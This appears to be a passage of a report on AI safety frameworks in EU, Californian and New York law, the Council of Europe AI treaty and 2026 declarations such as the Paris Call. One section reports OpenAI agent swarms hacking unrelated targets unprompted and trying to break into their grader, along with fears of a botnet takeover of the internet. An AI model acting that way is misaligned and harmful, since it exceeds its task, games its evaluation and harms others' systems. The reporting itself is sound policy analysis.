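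Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was missing when the alliance's commitments were renewed and slightly expanded in the same month. A reader commenting on their article disputes this, describing the second text as a plan for future work that companies did not yet have to sign. The reader adds that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they had carried out the first commitments. Those disclosures, like most of the Western frameworks, are the companies' own accounts of what they do.

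## AI company safety frameworks in law and in the first AI treaty, 2024 to mid-2026

In Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to hold back dangerous models and to publish safety frameworks. The ministers who met there left the first promise out of their statement, but legislators took up the second. By March 2026 the European Union, California and New York had all adopted rules requiring the largest AI developers to write a safety framework, though no treaty required one.

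### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 states the duty in a few lines and leaves open how a company should meet it.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplied the detail in a chapter on safety and security, published on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency and copyright. According to the European Commission, the safety and security chapter concerns only the small number of companies that Article 55 covers.

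Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that sign can point to the Code as evidence that they comply, while others must find another way to show it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The first commitment in the safety chapter is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework for managing systemic risk, in the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The company must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, it defines tiers of risk, tests its model against them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company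 may not put the model on the market until it has reduced the risk. The company sends the framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and some models also need outside evaluators.

The company sets the tiers itself, but they must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must describe abilities the model does not yet have.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, test a model and order a company to withdraw it. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

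CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the safety chapter might shape what governments elsewhere expect of AI developers. OpenAI provided some evidence for this when it wrote a single document to satisfy both the EU and California.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. The next bill, SB 53, followed that advice, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier proposals would also have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some systems.

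Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the digest at CalMatters.

The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches a threshold, how it protects model weights and who inside the company is responsible. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

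A company violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish it, or makes a false statement about following it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have prohibited a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced much of the text with language from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and use the same definition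 of catastrophic risk.

| | European Union | California | New York (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company writes | Framework, and a report on each model | Framework, and a report on each model | The same as California |
| Must it do what it wrote? | Signatories commit to it, and the Act's own duty to reduce risk applies anyway | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks | The AI Office, with outside evaluators for some models | The Attorney General, after the event | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General |
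| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
| Who sets the danger threshold | The company, but the AI Office can reject its judgement | The company | The company, though the new office can issue rules |

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million and the largest Californian fine $1 million. A $1 million fine will not change a decision about a model worth billions, but a public finding that the company had broken its commitments might.

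New York's new office could eventually matter more than the wording of the RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls parts of the act a marked departure from California's law, and the office's power to write rules is among the main differences. If the office used that power to define an adequate threshold, New York would go beyond California without a new statute.

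The original bills for both American laws would have prohibited the release of a dangerous model, but that provision was removed before the governor signed or shortly afterward. Under the final laws, the only prohibition is whatever the company has written into its own framework.

### Washington against the state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In the summer of 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from the budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same executive order he threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws.

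An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Only Congress or a court can override one. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

The states left some room for federal rules. Under New York's RAISE Act, the new office may accept a federal law or federal guidance in place of its own rules on reporting incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for others "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". AI companies have their own reason to care about federal legislation, since a single federal law would spare them from following several state ones. That law could be stricter or looser than California's.

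### How two companies reworded the promise to stop

The American laws have the same problem with changing editions as the solvent treaty has with its storage manual, except that each company writes its own safety framework and the laws apply whichever version is current. How much this matters depends on how often companies rewrite the important parts. Anthropic has revised its framework several times since 2023, and OpenAI replaced the first version of its own in April 2025.

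| Date | Company | When it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It pauses training if its models advance faster than its safety measures |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | It stops developing a model whose risk, after safeguards, is still "critical" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | The promise stays, but fixed tests no longer decide when a model has reached a threshold |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It halts at "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards |
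| February 2026 | Anthropic | It commits to delay only if it is well ahead of its rivals, or if all of them are careful too |

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy grouped models into safety levels. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures could not keep up. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless measures kept the risk acceptable.

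The company had already adjusted the surrounding rules by then. In a dated list of the changes, Anthropic (2026) admits to several shortfalls in the policy's first year, including finishing one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The new version extended the interval to six months because rushed testing had produced worse results. In May 2025, eight days before first applying a security standard to a model, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level.

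Anthropic's ability to revise the policy also allowed it to make the policy stricter. In 2024 it added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and in 2025 it added another for models that help state weapons programmes.

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 changed the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding safety standards are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its two promises to delay development both concern models able to automate AI research. One applies if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the other if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk.

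Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, though that situation is likely and is the one in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to do so.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the newest models. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation were behind the change.

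The argument is serious, because a pledge by one firm cannot bind its rivals. But Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had to. The argument also suits a company that wants to keep selling. In his commentary on the change, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, an idea that California and New York then put into law, but he concludes that Anthropic itself has now basically given up on hard commitments.

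OpenAI changed its promise differently, by changing what it assesses. Under OpenAI (2023), the company scored each model's risk after safeguards and could not further develop any model that still scored "critical". Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI instead measures a model's capabilities and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. At the Critical level, it is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it also decides when the halt ends.

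The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad of the update overall but wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

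### OpenAI's framework in practice, August 2026

OpenAI soon had to apply its rule on Critical models. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

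Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the details. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some work on Astra had continued in more isolated computer systems, and much of the rest would stay paused until it could move to those systems. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which Astra played no part.

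On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later, 27 days after the first warning, with stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

The framework affected the company's conduct by giving staff a threshold to test against and the public a reason to expect a response. OpenAI reports great cost and delay to its research. Work slowed but did not fully stop, which the wording allows, since work could resume wherever OpenAI judged that its own new standard was met. In the 2025 text, OpenAI also said it expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical. In mid-August 2026, when Astra may already have been Critical, OpenAI still described that revision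 as future work. Late in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind, and added that the company was still writing the rules for it.

### One document for the law and another for the promise

California's Attorney General could not easily have used the halt clause against OpenAI, because the clause is not in the framework that OpenAI wrote for California. On 28 May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains separate, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

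OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its legal document define the highest level of cyber capability in almost the same words. Only the Preparedness Framework attaches an instruction to halt development. The legal document, in which this level is the third of three tiers, rules out deployment while the remaining risk exceeds what OpenAI considers acceptable. If OpenAI applies the definition consistently, Astra is already in the top tier, and the company would have to add a fourth, because the EU Code requires a tier that the model has not reached.

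Anthropic similarly separates its "voluntary" Responsible Scaling Policy from its compliance documents for laws such as SB 53, according to a footnote in the policy. When it dropped its unilateral promise from the policy eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, it was therefore changing a document that the law did not cover.

A company has good reasons to keep its voluntary safety framework separate from its legally enforceable one. Lawyers will want the enforceable document to promise only what the company is sure it can do, and a single text might have ended up just as cautious. OpenAI's voluntary framework may be more ambitious because nobody can sue over it. Abbott and Snidal noticed the same trade-off between enforceability and ambition in governments' promises.

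Legal requirements also added risks that OpenAI had left out of its own framework. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its voluntary Preparedness Framework tracks, because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Its 2026 legal document covers manipulation again because the EU Code requires it, though OpenAI calls its approach to the risk exploratory and sets no tiers for it. The legal document also sets a lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, which is close to the figures in California's statute. The voluntary framework covers events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

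A company can change the tests and thresholds in its safety framework, and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold, but it cannot remove a risk that the law names or raise a figure that the law fixes.

Suppose a company's legally required safety framework bars the release of any model that scores above 50 on a test of weapons knowledge, and a new model scores 56. California can fine the company if it releases the model under that limit, but if the company first raises the limit to 60, the release complies with its framework. The company then has 30 days to publish the revised framework and justify the change, so the public may learn of the new limit after the model is on sale. The company must still be willing to defend its justification to journalists, investors and its own staff, but no official has to approve it.

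In the EU, the Commission would have the authority to decide that a score of 56 was too dangerous even if the same edit made the framework allow it, because the duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the AI Act. Its staff would have to overrule the company's experts, relying mostly on the company's own evidence. A regulator with a year's experience may hesitate to do that.

Companies still face some internal checks when they revise their own frameworks. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. At OpenAI, material changes to the legal document go to the board of its Irish subsidiary and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Directors can refuse a change that managers want, but they answer to the same organisation.

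Anthropic itself thinks this arrangement is inadequate for the industry. Its policy says third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. To avoid "a race to the bottom", it also wants governments to harmonise their standards of evidence, which would be a task for an agreement between states.

### The Council of Europe's convention

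The first binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and it let non-member states join the talks. It adopted the text in May 2024, the same month as the Seoul summit, and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The first signatories included the EU, the United States, Britain, Norway and Israel. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025.

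The treaty took little from the companies' safety frameworks. It sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities, and its principles, such as dignity, equality, privacy and accountability, come from human rights law. Each party must have measures to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems, and must consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with human rights.

Under Article 3, a party must apply the whole treaty to its public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, it need only "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each party formally declares whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main obligations to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may amend the declaration later.

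This choice was a compromise. American negotiators had not wanted the obligations to apply automatically to the private sector, while the EU already had a law that regulated companies. Supporters could argue that a treaty with a flexible article that included the United States, where most frontier developers are based, was worth more than a stricter one that did not. The drawback is that two parties can sign the same treaty and accept very different duties. Under the usual duty to ensure, a state chooses only the means, but here it also has a say in which obligations its companies must meet.

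The treaty also does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It largely excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use. At Seoul, the companies promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain, but much of that development would fall outside the treaty.

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It was still not in force at the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature. While a signatory decides whether to ratify, its only obligation is not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The Trump administration has shown no interest in submitting the treaty to the Senate.

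If the EU becomes a party, it intends to carry out the convention through the AI Act. Safety frameworks, which companies first wrote for themselves, would then help the EU meet an obligation to other states. They would connect to the treaty in three steps, from the company's framework to the Code of Practice, from the Code to the Act, and from the Act to the convention. The other parties could ask the EU to report on its measures, but could not insist on frameworks, because the convention does not mention them.

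### New promises in New Delhi

Companies kept making voluntary promises while these laws took effect. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a group of developers that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Indian firms such as Sarvam promised to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also promised to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings, especially for users in poorer countries.

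These promises address a gap, since most safety tests are in English and a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili. Unlike the Seoul commitments, they do not cover risk thresholds or the conditions for withholding a model. At the summit, dozens of governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a separate declaration, also non-binding, that called for secure and trustworthy AI.

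## Joint declarations by states and AI companies, September to December 2026

Within months of AI companies' promises in New Delhi, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, had hacked into other organisations' systems. Between September and December, governments and companies responded with an accord at the White House, a joint declaration in Paris and several proposals for binding rules.

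### Agents that hacked without instructions

The most serious case was the Hugging Face incident that had contributed to OpenAI's slowdown in August. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task without being told to. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to break into the "grader", the program that scored its performance. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), adds that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites.

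Amodei gave two reasons to slow down the improvement of AI models: the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. He thought recursive self-improvement had drastically sped up progress since the summer. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei's essay within hours of its publication on 12 September. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its direction.

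Experts interviewed by the Associated Press thought the companies were also seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, shortly before selling shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of human extinction distracted from present dangers such as military uses of AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years. The companies have something to gain, but they disclosed the hacking themselves, and it embarrassed them.

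### Four initiatives in one week

On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland and Norway led the initiative. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and the text stayed open for others to endorse.

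The Call for Control first asked companies, none of which signed it, to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory" testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The leaders asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Crossing a threshold would therefore lead governments to meet, whereas at Seoul a threshold was the point at which a company would stop unless it could reduce the risk.

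Press accounts made the Call for Control sound stronger than it is. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a call for binding international oversight in place of corporate self-regulation. The text does not contain the word "binding", and it only proposes exploring an institution.

The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September, which Altman attended. Council decisions, unlike declarations, can bind every UN member. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required all states, without a treaty, to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private actors. A similar resolution on AI would fail if the United States or China vetoed it. President Trump told the General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Hours later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain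 as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the United States and China agreed to establish a channel for handling AI incidents, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It resembles the UN's directory of contacts for serious cyber incidents. Officials can use such a channel to warn or question each other, but it does not require either government to prevent incidents. It does connect the two governments whose companies lead the field, including China, which had signed neither the Seoul ministers' statement nor the Call for Control.

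On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also suggested that an international institution might do for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. He thought it too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake. The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework.

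A framework convention sets out general duties, creates institutions, and leaves exact limits to later agreements, as the ozone treaties did. The 1992 climate convention has the same design, and its parties still argue about how much each must cut its emissions. A framework convention on AI would let governments start before they agree on thresholds, but it would not by itself make a company do anything.

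### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies each agreed to build "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. They also promised to work to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

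The US government signed the accord but committed itself to little. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, calling the standards "voluntary on behalf of the industry". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. He also spoke of appointing a board of about ten people to oversee them.

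The promise to use an outside auditor is firmer than anything in the companies' 2023 commitments to the White House. But the American chemical association also brought in outside auditors, with no discernible effect on its members' emissions. The AI companies' auditors will likewise check controls that each company has designed for itself. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

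The signatories wrote in the accord that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in "laws and regulations". In 2023 the companies and the government had treated regulation as something to expect, but in 2026 they described it as a possibility.

### The leaders' meeting of 28 October

Norway and Finland followed up the Call for Control with a video meeting of leaders on 28 October. The European Commission and 22 countries took part, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries pilot a scheme for reporting AI incidents. They would agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then test how to exchange it securely before considering anything wider.

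Wong based his proposal on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. He pointed out that almost everything governments know about the safety of frontier models comes from the developers, although users also see serious failures. Many of these failures cause no harm, so there is no existing duty to report them. A scheme that collected them would give governments evidence that the companies had not selected.

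Aviation's practice of learning from accidents rests partly on binding law, since the 1944 Chicago Convention requires a state to open an inquiry into certain accidents on its territory. Wong proposed starting with the practice and settling its legal form later, which is how many voluntary codes began. The countries at the meeting have not announced that they will run the proposed pilot.

### The Paris AI Call, clause by clause

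On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The Élysée published the resulting declaration as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for it, along with the G7's Hiroshima process, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control.

Governments and companies signed the same text, so "we" sometimes covers both. Other clauses bind only "policy makers" or only "developers". The table groups the clauses by whom they cover, using the full text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

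| Subject | Who promises | What they promise | How they qualify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for testing models and managing risk | Everyone | They are "committed to establishing" it | It builds on existing frameworks and has no date |
| Test results | Everyone | They "agree to publish" them in a standard format | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Safety standards | Everyone | They "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Only with standards that national authorities have "established or recognized" |
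| Laws on large-scale damage | Governments | They "recognize the need" for clear responsibility | No promise to legislate |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | They "commit to offer" secure, confidential ones | For concerns about systemic risks, on "reasonable grounds" |
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | They "commit to disclose" them | No date or recipient |
| Outside testing | Developers | They commit to support it | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate" |
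| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | They "commit to implement" them, including for training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" |
| Removal of a model's safeguards | Developers | They "acknowledge the risk" | The benefits of open models must be preserved |
| Internal governance | Developers | They are "committed to working on" a clear structure with independent oversight | No date |
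| Incident alerts | Everyone | They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The developers' firmest promise is to have shutdown mechanisms for their models, including models in training and models that only company staff use. The promise therefore covers the kind of agent that escaped from a test. But the companies did not say when they would use the mechanisms. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Paris text contains no threshold. A company could sign both texts and keep its Paris promise while weakening its rule for when staff must stop.

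Governments made their most definite promise about whistleblowers. The promise is easy to check, because an employee either has a confidential channel to an official or does not. Only a government can make it, since a company cannot very credibly protect its staff from its own retaliation.

The clause on safety standards comes closest to treaty language. "We commit to ensure strict compliance" resembles the duty to ensure, but "we" includes the companies, and the duty depends on the standards that each country's authorities have chosen. The EU's AI Act already sets some standards for France, Finland and the Netherlands. A government that has set no standards has nothing to enforce, and the declaration does not oblige it to set any.

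The promise on outside testing is the weakest of the main promises. It uses the word "appropriate" twice and says testing should be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that does not admit outside evaluators can argue that keeping them out is its existing practice. Six weeks earlier, at the White House, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to an independent auditor with fewer conditions, though that auditor was to examine the company's controls rather than its models.

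On incidents, the signatories recognised the value of aligning how they classify them, and agreed to explore whether a mechanism would help and how much it should cover. They did not adopt Wong's pilot. The agreement is milder than their introduction, where they wrote of the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in incident reporting.

No clause provides for progress reports, a secretariat, a penalty or a way to leave. A signatory that loses interest can simply do nothing.

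### Who signed in Paris and who stayed away

The published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. Its list of six governments may come from an earlier version. The Dutch government is the better source for which governments signed, because it is a signatory itself. Together, the two lists name nine governments and ten companies.

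The United States did not sign the Paris text, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Neither of the Paris lists includes xAI or Amazon. Of the 20 countries in the Call for Control, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on the Paris lists. Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore are among those missing. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to sign both the Paris text and the White House accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk signed in Washington but not in Paris, and Microsoft did the reverse.

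CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, complained that the declaration is too weak. The text supports this criticism, since it sets no shared risk limits, deadlines or penalties, and several clauses only recognise that something would be valuable. The signatories start from the claim that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Macron said that everyone at the meeting had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation, shared alerts after serious incidents, and responsibility for developers.

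The signatory states also gained promises that a treaty among themselves could not have secured. The American government did not sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made commitments directly to nine other governments. A company's signature can therefore extend an agreement into a country whose government refuses it, as Zhipu's did at Seoul. However, the company can withdraw its signature just as easily, and the country's other companies may not sign.

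### Calls for a global agreement within a year

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A year is enough for a declaration, but recent treaties took much longer. States needed about five years to agree on the UN cybercrime convention, and the Council of Europe's AI convention still needed ratifications more than a year after it opened for signature.

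A week later Burnham proposed a plan with a similar timetable. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that Britain would use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham wants countries to agree on four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice and step in when it does not. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the wrong hands.

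Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The institute told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Developers might therefore be unable to meet a treaty requirement to prove their models safe, but the limits of current science would not stop them from admitting inspectors.

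The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because it includes both the United States and China, but it also has to persuade them. Hassabis endorsed Burnham's proposal, but Trump had promised in September that he would "never stifle" the technology.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and allow embedded evaluators. Speed limits would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and other rules would pace frontier model development in general.

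Embedded evaluators are outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access to a company. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to the idea in September and has since begun working with such evaluators.

According to VandeHei and Allen, the speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that governments should have the power to block training or releases, and argued that only a law could ensure that every company complied.

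Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. It wants the law to require a 60-day wait for everybody. The difference follows from its reasoning in February for giving up its unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment.

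Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. His earlier essay proposed three steps: evaluators in each company, then common standards and limits among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He expected some cooperation among companies to need government support because it was "legally challenging". He was probably thinking of competition law, which also limited what chemical makers and banks could agree among themselves. A statute or treaty that imposed the wait would remove that difficulty.

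### OpenAI's shared limits and the problem of measuring them

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable.

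In *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian researcher Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, as companies do under their current safety frameworks. If an outside body made that decision, a movable limit would still hold until that body moved it.

Whoever decides would need a common measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The score depends on the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came:

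> loss = −(1/N) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), for a passage of N tokens
>
> perplexity = e^loss

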